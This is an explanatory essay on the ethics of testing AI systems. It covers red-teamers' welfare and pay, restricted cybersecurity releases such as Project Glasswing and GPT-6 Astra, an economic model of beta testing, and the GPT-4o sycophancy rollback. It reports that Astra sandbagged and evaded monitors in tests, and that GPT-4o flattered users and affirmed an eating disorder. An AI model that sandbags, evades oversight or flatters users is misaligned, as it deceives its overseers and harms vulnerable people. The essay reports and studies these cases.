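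Automation could increase the amount of harmful text one person reads. The Korean participants produced about 3.5 harmful answers an hour, so one of them would need more than 140 hours to produce 500. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer could read 500 from an automated system in about 17 hours. But she would not have to play the attacker, which may be the worst part of the job.

### Does consent with pay settle the matter?

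A red-teamer who knows what the work involves and accepts a fee she considers fair seems to have little to complain about. Adults take other unpleasant jobs on the same terms, and forbidding this one would be condescending. Her consent is also better informed than that of most people exposed to a new AI system, because she knows the model may produce something vile.

Payment can compensate a tester fairly if it covers the risk as well as her time. Suppose a company pays $25 an hour extra for testing with violent material, and a tester works 200 hours, earning an extra $5,000. If the work has a 10% chance of causing an illness that costs her $24,500 in therapy and lost earnings, her expected loss is $2,450. The extra pay is about twice that, so the deal looks good beforehand, but a tester who falls ill is still $19,500 short. The company could instead pay a smaller premium and promise to cover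 treatment and lost earnings for anyone who gets ill. That would do more for the person who is harmed, and it would work even though nobody knows the actual risk.

Payment can also put pressure on people with few alternatives. An intern who needs a reference, or a contractor who needs this month's rent, may agree to read things they would refuse if they had another offer. In medical trials, ethics committees worry that a high fee will tempt people to ignore the danger. A low fee doesn't protect red-teamers, because it still attracts those who most need the money and pays them less.

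Turning away people who have few alternatives would leave them worse off, because they would lose the income. That is a good reason not to ban the work. But a company can exploit a contractor even if she gains from the deal, by using her lack of alternatives to give her worse terms than it would have to give anyone else. One test is whether the company's own engineers would accept the same work at the same rate with the same support. If they would refuse, the contractor's agreement is better evidence that she needs the money than that the terms are fair.

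Deciding what to do is harder when the people best able to find a fault are also those it hurts most. The Korean participants based their attacks on memories of discrimination that an outsider might never have thought of, such as how parents talk about a private tutor from the wrong university. Participants who reported putting in more effort also tended to lose more self-esteem. Paying testers for each successful attack would make this worse, because they would earn most by returning to whatever hurt them most.

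Not hiring testers from minority groups would spare them this harm, but if nobody else finds a fault, other members of those groups will encounter it after release, without warning or pay. It seems better to let testers decide for themselves whether to take the work, provided that the company doesn't pressure its few minority employees to volunteer. Kim and colleagues suggest counting a good answer from the model as a result too, so that testers don't have to draw out an insult to succeed. They paid each participant $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour, even if the participant didn't finish. This removed the financial incentive to continue, though the rate looks low for expertise that few people have.

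Testers also accept the distress for a purpose. One Korean participant said the process had hurt her, but she hoped it would make AI a little more ethical. If the company ignores her findings, she has suffered for nothing, and the fee doesn't make up for that. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find ever get fixed. A boss who wants the system's defenders to beat the red team is therefore letting down his testers as well as his future customers. Consent and pay can justify asking someone to do this work only if the company also looks after her and acts on serious findings.

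### Protections and the evidence for them

Most of the evidence on how to protect testers comes from research on content moderators, and most of it is correlational. The table lists the main protections.

| Protection | What it could involve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Short sessions, a mix of subjects, small or grey images, no sound | In a survey of 188 moderators, those who saw distressing material more often had more lasting distress. Research on image moderation found that grey images made the work easier without impairing judgement. |
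| Right to decline a subject | Refusing to test for child abuse, for example, without losing pay or later work | Companies and researchers recommend it, but there seems to be no trial. One of the 20 Korean participants stopped early. |
| Paid recovery time | Breaks and a debriefing during working hours | The Korean participants had both, but the researchers took their last measurements before the break, so its effect is unknown. |
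| Counselling | Therapists who know the work and don't report to the employer | In another survey, moderators who had counselling available were less distressed, but using it made no significant difference. |
| Support from colleagues | Regular group discussions, which confidentiality agreements should allow | In the same survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. |
| Aftercare | Free counselling for months after a contract ends | Moderators have reported problems long after leaving the job. There seems to be no test of aftercare for red-teamers. |

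The most distressed people are the most likely to seek counselling, so the survey result doesn't show that therapy is useless. Some moderators stayed away because they feared that the counsellor would report them to their employer, and others because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. The organisers at DEF CON had therapists on call and, when nobody used them, took that as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it. *AURA* (2024) recommends support suited to each worker and warns that offering it is not enough unless everyone from the team to the leadership promotes it.

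A right to decline also protects only the testers who use it. Most of the Korean participants wanted to continue, including some whose distress had risen, so a time limit set beforehand may protect them better than an invitation to stop. Pendse and colleagues borrow a comparison from conflict photographers, who treat disturbing images like radiation and track their dose. They also recommend that testers deliberately step out of the role afterwards and talk about it with others, as actors do after playing a disturbing part. A separate account for attacks could help remote workers step out of the role. These proposals are sensible and would cost little, but they rest on analogies with other professions.

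Aftercare matters most for contractors, because their support usually ends with the job. Someone who starts having nightmares six weeks later may have no employer to turn to. Union health insurance partly solves this problem for American screen actors, who work for many studios but can qualify by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. AI companies could pay into a similar fund for each hour of red-teaming they buy, whichever firm supplies the tester. A low eligibility threshold would be important, since a few weeks of very disturbing work might harm someone.

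### Testers whom nobody hired

Some people without a contract also look for faults in AI models. They can find problems that a company would rather not look for, and they are free to publish them unless they have signed a confidentiality agreement. But developers' terms of use commonly forbid eliciting the kind of output that red-teamers are paid to elicit, so an independent tester could lose her account or face legal action.

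In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which developers would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, or suspend their accounts for it. A developer could object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Rules on what to test and how to report it would help, as long as someone other than the developer settles disputes. The developer has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing test was done in bad faith.

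A company's promise, however generous, binds only that company. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make it legal to generate or keep sexual images of children. Testing for such images has to remain with organisations legally allowed to do it.

Developers let some outsiders test their systems, but on the developers' terms. Pendse and colleagues mention the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, whose experts join particular projects, and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults. The company running a bounty decides which faults count and may require testers to keep them confidential. The pay can also be poor. If 100 people each spend 40 hours on a $20,000 bounty that only one can win, they earn an average of $5 an hour, and 99 get nothing. All 100 may have read disturbing output, so a company that runs a bounty on such material should offer counselling to everyone who takes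 part.

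## Selected customers first: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike red-teamers, the organisations chosen for a restricted release use the model for their own work and may pay for it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models this way because the models were very good at finding security flaws in software. These organisations were the first to encounter the models' faults, but they could repair their own systems before attackers had equally capable models.

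OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. A few research groups could study the larger versions before their public release. OpenAI could not take back any of these releases, because anyone could keep a copy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can still withdraw access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

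### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

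Anthropic said it released Mythos to selected customers first because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected attackers to get similar models before long and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

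Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It would first add new safeguards to a less dangerous Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. This order is sensible, though safeguards that hold on a weaker model may not hold on a stronger one. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, people outside the programme could read a 244-page description of Mythos, the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

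By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that verifying flaws, reporting them and writing fixes now took longer than finding them, so Anthropic began moving its support towards that work. It also extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, eight weeks after the launch partners got it. Many of the new organisations came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

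These lessons were about the partners' software. The June announcement gives no figures on the model's faults, such as how many of its reports were false alarms or whether it damaged anything while searching. The announcement is therefore good evidence that early access helped the partners, but it gives little information about how much risk they took.

In October Anthropic widened access again. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access.

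### The two queues for Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the ordinary version and the advanced cybersecurity functions separately.

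On 3 September, OpenAI released the ordinary version to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for approved defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) lists the price for developers as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

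The advanced functions went to a much smaller group of "alpha testers", people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The group includes the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with these testers before extending access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for defensive work.

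Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got Astra first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time for that, since repairs were still the bottleneck for Glasswing's partners after eight weeks. If the public was safer when Astra reached ordinary customers, it was mostly because of limits on what the ordinary version would do.

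OpenAI's published evidence on those limits came from its own tests before the launch. In tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

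But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. It could deliberately perform badly without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. These results still make a score of zero attempts somewhat less reassuring, and the alpha testers were trying the model on systems that many other people rely on.

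### Both a burden and a privilege

Early users have to deal with problems that later users may never see. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and long tasks with no apparent connection to security. A false report of a flaw wastes an engineer's afternoon, but a model that exceeds its instructions inside a power company could do far more damage, including to customers who did not know the company was trying a new model.

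Still, these organisations wanted access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes the project as giving defenders "a head start". Unlike a healthy volunteer in a drug trial, a Glasswing partner gets something valuable from the test itself. People who maintain free software without pay need help with the extra work, but it's hard to see why a large bank would need usage credits to take part.

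Access also has commercial value. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners in OpenAI's programme, and both were launch partners in Glasswing. Approved partners can build OpenAI's cybersecurity models into the products and services they sell, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A security firm that neither developer chose has to compete without that access.

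Organisations left out get some protection, because when a partner repairs Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody looks for flaws in the booking system that a small hospital wrote for itself. The repairs can also hurt organisations that are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

The difference matters more as attackers catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, which is at most 0.1% of that total if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

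### Who should choose the partners

The developer is the obvious candidate to choose the early partners, since it knows what the model can do and can cut off a partner that misuses it. Anthropic's criteria were also reasonable. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so securing one of them protects many people outside the organization.

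Both developers also sell to the organisations they choose for early access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners and offer Mythos to other participants through their cloud services. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. A developer may therefore prefer a large customer to a small water company that needs the model more. Anthropic's April announcement named the launch partners but not the other 40 or so, and OpenAI kept most of its list secret. Attackers could use a published list to decide whose accounts to steal, but a developer could instead publish how many partners it has in each industry and how many of them are also its customers.

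Governments have a better claim to speak for the public, but they also have their own interests. On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was seeking wider access to the model. Within two weeks, the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks on adding partners were continuing. It added about 150 partners in June.

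The security objection is serious because the risk of a breach grows with every partner, and people outside the programme carry much of it. To illustrate with invented figures, if each partner had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be 22% with 50 partners, 45% with 120 and 63% with 200.

The government's objection about computing power is weaker because it wanted to use the model itself, and a user gains when fewer others have access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) explains that the two sides were also only starting to recover from a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether officials were judging its partners or Anthropic itself. The government can also do more than object.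 Anthropic reports that an export control directive required it to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like this. Such a body could also choose the partners, using published criteria and barring members from decisions they would gain from. It should ask how many people an attack on the applicant would hurt, whether the applicant could keep its access secure, and whether someone else could search its software instead. The last question would favour a small hospital over a bank that already employs hundreds of security specialists. If the hospital can't run the model safely, the body could pay an approved security firm to search its systems. The developer should keep the power to cut off a partner immediately, because a committee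 would be too slow in an emergency.

### Why a firm tests too little

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an economics preprint that discusses Glasswing, examines when a developer would choose a limited release without being told to. The developer first decides whether to sell an AI system to everyone or beta test it on a limited group. Later, it uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

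Let u be the system's value to a user, minus any harm she expects to herself. The developer charges her u. Each additional user also causes a small expected harm h to each of N households, for example by making fraud easier, so the total harm is N × h. The developer counts only its own share, χh, where χ is 0 if it suffers no harm and 1 if it suffers as much as one household.

The developer skips the test and sells to everyone if u ≥ χh. Society should want this only if u ≥ (N + χ)h. If a million households would each pay $10, a developer with χ = 1 tests only when h is above $10, but society would want a test once h is above about a thousandth of a cent. The developer releases a system it should have tested first when h is between those values. A developer with χ = 0 never tests. Developers may also be more optimistic than everyone else, which lowers their estimate of h and widens the gap.

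When the developer does test, it exposes too many people. The chance that a test on m users gives an answer is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest group that guarantees an answer and α is between 0 and 1, so each extra person raises that chance by less than the one before. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of an answer, and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance.

The best group size is κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ, where Λ is the expected future gain from having an answer divided by the expected net loss from exposing one more user now. The developer's Λ is too high because the developer ignores most of that loss and expects less harm. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a developer whose Λ is three times society's wants a group nine times as large, or the maximum if that is smaller.

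Guerreiro and colleagues regard Glasswing as the kind of voluntary beta test that their model predicts, but the comparison is only partly convincing. In the model, a test only produces information, whereas Glasswing's partners were also repairing software, which made a later release less dangerous. The model's households are also identical, so the model can be used to work out how many people should go first but not which people. For a hacking tool, one criminal among the first 50 users could matter more than another thousand honest users. Glasswing does show that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it could sell, whether because it expects to suffer if things go wrong or because it cares about other people.

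### Why approval or testing alone is not enough

One remedy is to make the developer pay for harm after it occurs. In the model, this works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk and the developer can pay. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases too readily. A tax set beforehand could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. Pessimistic developers would pay a lower tax, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

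Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-step rule. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator requires a beta test and limits its size, then uses the result to approve the release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It would have little to base its approval on without a test, and it couldn't stop a developer from ignoring a bad result if it had no power to refuse approval.

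In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. They recommended combining tests with liability, so that developers wouldn't need permission to release. The newer version replaces liability with approval because it accounts for disagreement about the risks.

The change makes the result depend heavily on the regulator. The model measures welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as society. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, the same rule blocks useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that large firms may capture a regulator. The rule is also unsuitable for a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. If the test itself puts the system in everyone's hands,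 its results come too late to inform the decision to release, so the regulator can only allow or forbid the release.

Financial regulators already use a similar approach called a "sandbox", in which firms try products on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. The European Union's AI Act also provides for them. The United States has relied more on legal action after something goes wrong, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

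### An invented example

Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer 100, which is also the system's whole benefit to society. The release has a 30% chance of doing 400 of harm to other people. A test costs 5 and reveals whether the system is harmful.

Suppose an AI system would bring society 100 in benefits, has a 30% chance of causing 400 in harm, and costs 5 to test. Releasing it untested is worth 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20 to society. Testing it, and withholding it if it's harmful, is worth 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. A firm that pays for none of the harm expects 100 from an untested release, so it has no reason to test.

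The table shows what happens if the firm is liable, but only up to a cap.

| Liability cap | Firm's expected profit without a test | Firm's expected profit with a test | What the firm chooses | Value to society | Value to society if testing is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | Untested release | −20 | −25 |
| 50 | 85 | 80 | Untested release | −20 | −25 |
| 110 | 67 | 65 | Untested release | −20 | 65 |
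| 150 | 55 | 65 | Test, then withhold if harmful | 65 | 65 |

With a cap of 50, the firm still makes 50 by releasing a system it knows to be harmful, so compulsory testing only wastes the cost of the test. With a cap of 110, it would lose 10 by releasing after a bad result, so it would withhold the system, but it slightly prefers not to test. A compulsory test then makes society better off by 85. The firm tests voluntarily when the cap is above about 117, because 100 − 0.3 × cap is then below 65.

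A regulator that had to decide without a test would refuse, since −20 is worse than 0. Society would get 0 and lose the 70% chance of a good system. In practice, a firm that expected a refusal might pay for a test to change the regulator's mind, as drug companies do. With both a test and the power to refuse, society gets 65 whatever the cap is.

Unlimited liability wouldn't always be enough either. A firm that puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 30% expects 96 from an untested release, even if it would have to pay all 400, and 94 if it tests. It would therefore release the system without testing.

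The example so far has assumed that the test harms no one. Suppose instead that a test on 10% of users always detects a harmful system, but that such a system does 40 of harm to those users. A test on 1% of users limits that harm to 4 but misses one harmful system in ten. The large test is worth 53 to everyone combined, and the small one 54.8. A firm that has to test, has its liability capped at 110 and pays nothing for harm during the test values them at 65 and 64.7, so it chooses the large one. If it had to compensate its test group in full, it would choose the small one, because compensation would average 12 for the large test and 1.2 for the small one.

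### Insurance and harms too large to pay for

Compulsory insurance could make up for a firm's lack of money. If the developer in the example had to insure the full 400, an insurer that put the chance of harm at 30% would charge at least 120 for an untested release, more than the firm would earn. After a clean test, the premium would fall to almost nothing. The firm would therefore test, and its own optimism would matter less because the insurer would set the premium using its own estimate of the risk.

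Compulsory insurance only works if insurers will sell it. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. One reason for their caution is that a single fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. If no insurer will offer cover, the requirement amounts to a ban on releases by any developer that can't put up the money itself. That may be right for a very dangerous system, but it would also keep small companies from releasing fairly safe ones.

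Victims also have to show which model caused the harm. A hospital whose records have been stolen may never learn whether the thief used Mythos, Astra or no AI at all. Guerreiro and colleagues see this difficulty as another reason to act before release.

Some harms would exceed what any developer or insurer could pay. A government could promise to cover losses above a limit, but taxpayers would then bear the risk. The developer would also have less reason to be careful unless the government charged it for the guarantee. A limited test with required approval still works in the economists' model when liability is capped, because the regulator controls the number of users directly.

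Even a small test can be too risky if one user can do enormous damage. An attacker who broke into a single partner's account could use the model against organisations that had never heard of the programme. Anthropic made its new partners meet security requirements before they got access. OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testing partners "recommended security controls" for riskier work. Those controls should be a condition of access to any model that can break into well-protected systems by itself.

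## Ordinary users as testers: gradual release of ChatGPT

People who open ChatGPT get whichever version OpenAI is running that day, without applying for early access. For a few days in April 2025, this was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

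### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Each score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

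Suppose, for illustration, that a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3, if quality counts for 90% of the total, but the flattering one scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, if quality and approval count equally. Training starts to favour flattery once approval counts for more than a third of the total.

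OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the launch | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
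| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares results | The users seemed to like it | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage |

The A/B test was the most misleading check because it measured user approval, much the same signal that had gone wrong in training. People tend to approve of a model that flatters them, so their approval was no evidence against flattery. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

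OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Not all of them would have used it that weekend, and OpenAI gave no figure for those who did.

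OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to all its users in about a day. If it had instead given the update to 1% of users, some 5 million people, for a week, the total exposure would have been about a fortieth of that from three days with all users. Those 5 million people would probably still have been enough for complaints about the flattery to reach the company.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an expert's impression. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would announce future updates and list their known limitations.

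### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is based on the idea that a company can't learn how to make a system safe without releasing it. Sam Altman told the TED conference in April 2025 that the company learns through "this iterative process of deploying them to the world" while the stakes are relatively low. Florida quotes the remark against him in its lawsuit, but there are good arguments for the policy.

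Laboratory tests miss some problems that appear in real use, partly because people keep finding new uses for chatbots. OpenAI says that in 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is a minor nuisance when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but it is dangerous when they ask whether to stop taking their medication. A tester in 2024 could have measured this tendency accurately and still underestimated the harm it could do.

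Small steps also make faults easier to trace and undo. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so when the April update went wrong, the company could return to a recent version. A company that saved up a year's changes for one release might find several faults at once and have only a year-old version to go back to.

Teachers, doctors and legislators can't prepare for a system they have never seen. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and asked for more rigorous testing. If the companies had waited another five years to release their chatbots, officials might have first encountered the problem in a far more capable model.

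The argument is strongest when people notice a fault quickly, the company can reverse it, and nobody suffers much in the meantime. The April update met the first two conditions fairly well. It is harder to know whether it met the third, because the update probably only annoyed most users, but a few may have been making serious decisions that weekend.

### Objections, and what a developer can reply

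The most obvious objection is that users don't know they are testing anything. OpenAI doesn't say that the people in its A/B test agreed to take part, and it didn't announce the full release either. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user asked when people would get an actual understanding of how the model changes from day to day. A developer could reply that everyone knows software changes, and that people who are told they have a new version may judge it differently. OpenAI could address the second concern as medical researchers do, by telling users they are in a trial without telling them which version they have.

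Users also can't judge the risk. OpenAI couldn't either, so it may seem unfair to hold this against the company alone, and adults use plenty of products they don't understand. But sycophancy is a particularly bad fault to leave to users, because the people it harms most may be the least likely to report it. Someone wrongly convinced that her neighbours are spying on her, for example, may be delighted with a model that agrees, and press the thumbs-up.

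Children and people in crisis use ChatGPT too. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them. This user was testing ChatGPT as a red-teamer would, but someone who had an eating disorder could have made the same request in earnest. A developer can reply that vulnerable people also benefit from a patient chatbot, and that testing has to include them at some point. That is a good reason to study their needs in small groups with professional help at hand, but not to include them in an unannounced release to everyone.

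Finally, the company gets most of the knowledge and can use it to build a more valuable product. Users benefit too, for example from a free version and, usually, a better model later. OpenAI also published what it had learned in April, so its competitors and critics could use it. Paying customers didn't wait while others found the faults, which counts in OpenAI's favour on Hansson's criterion of a fair system of risk-taking. But people with equal access to a model can still face unequal risks, and a person harmed in April may gain nothing from a better version in May.

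Iterative deployment can also become an excuse for testing less before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI has since set conditions for launches, including safety requirements it mentioned to Axios in November 2026, but its May 2025 account gives no minimum testing time.

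A fixed period wouldn't necessarily be better, since automated tests can now do in a day what once took weeks. Some harms take time to appear, however. OpenAI blamed the April update partly on short-term feedback, because it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A two-day trial can't reveal that users become dependent on a chatbot after two months, however many people take part. (The investigators who tested fialuridine on patients for a few weeks had the same problem.)

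### What the states claim

At least eleven US states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, not counting California, whose suit concerns laboratory tests.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main claims | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, a dangerous product and public nuisance | Alleges that OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o |
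| Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October, in separate courts | Misleading safety claims, and harm to children and other vulnerable users | Not the main issue |
| Texas | By 27 October | Deceptive marketing | Alleges that OpenAI released an "undertrained" product without adequate guardrails |
| Oregon | 17 November | Unlawful trade practices, negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance | Cites failures that another organisation found after release |

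Courts have yet to rule on these claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* points out that the eight October suits also refer to wrongful-death cases brought by families, which don't by themselves establish that OpenAI is liable. The company responded to the October suits by saying that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built protections for different ages, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It wants rules for the whole industry.

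Florida's suit has the most to do with testing. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a competing Google release. It alleges that OpenAI then spent one week on an evaluation that needed months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint takes much of this from press reports and former employees, so a court would still have to hear the evidence.

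Even if the allegations are true, a longer evaluation might not have protected the users in the case. According to the complaint, the team whose work was "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks. That team could have spent six months checking whether GPT-4o helped people make weapons without learning how it talked to a lonely teenager. Florida would have a better chance of winning on this point if it showed which test OpenAI skipped and what that test would have found.

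The complaint also misleadingly connects OpenAI's admission about flattery to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI was describing its update of 24 April, and Raine had died before then. The earlier version may well have had a milder form of the fault, since OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The New Indian Express' *Utter disregard for the risk to human life* mentions a Washington Post review of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This fits the suspicion of sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions.

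Oregon is suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes the state's evidence about ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. A research institute run by the advocacy group Common Sense Media gave this version more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases it offered no help, not even a hotline number. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points.

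If that result is right, it weakens OpenAI's best excuse, which is that it could not have foreseen how people would use its models. The company can argue this about GPT-4o, but by August 2026 it knew that teenagers in crisis turned to ChatGPT. It could have run the same 200 prompts before release without exposing any teenagers to the new system. The results depend on how the institute chose its prompts and judged the answers, and OpenAI may dispute both.

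Florida has also asked for something closer to a rule on testing. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. No ruling had been reported by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request. Some of the October suits also seek to restrict models that can improve themselves, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Penalties would come only after the harm, and a company with more than 900 million weekly users might treat them as a cost of doing business.

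### What European law requires of a test on people

Article 60 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for testing AI systems on people in real-world conditions before the systems go on sale. It covers the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and some police work. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority for approval, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. The developer must give special protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability, and must ensure that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed or disregarded.

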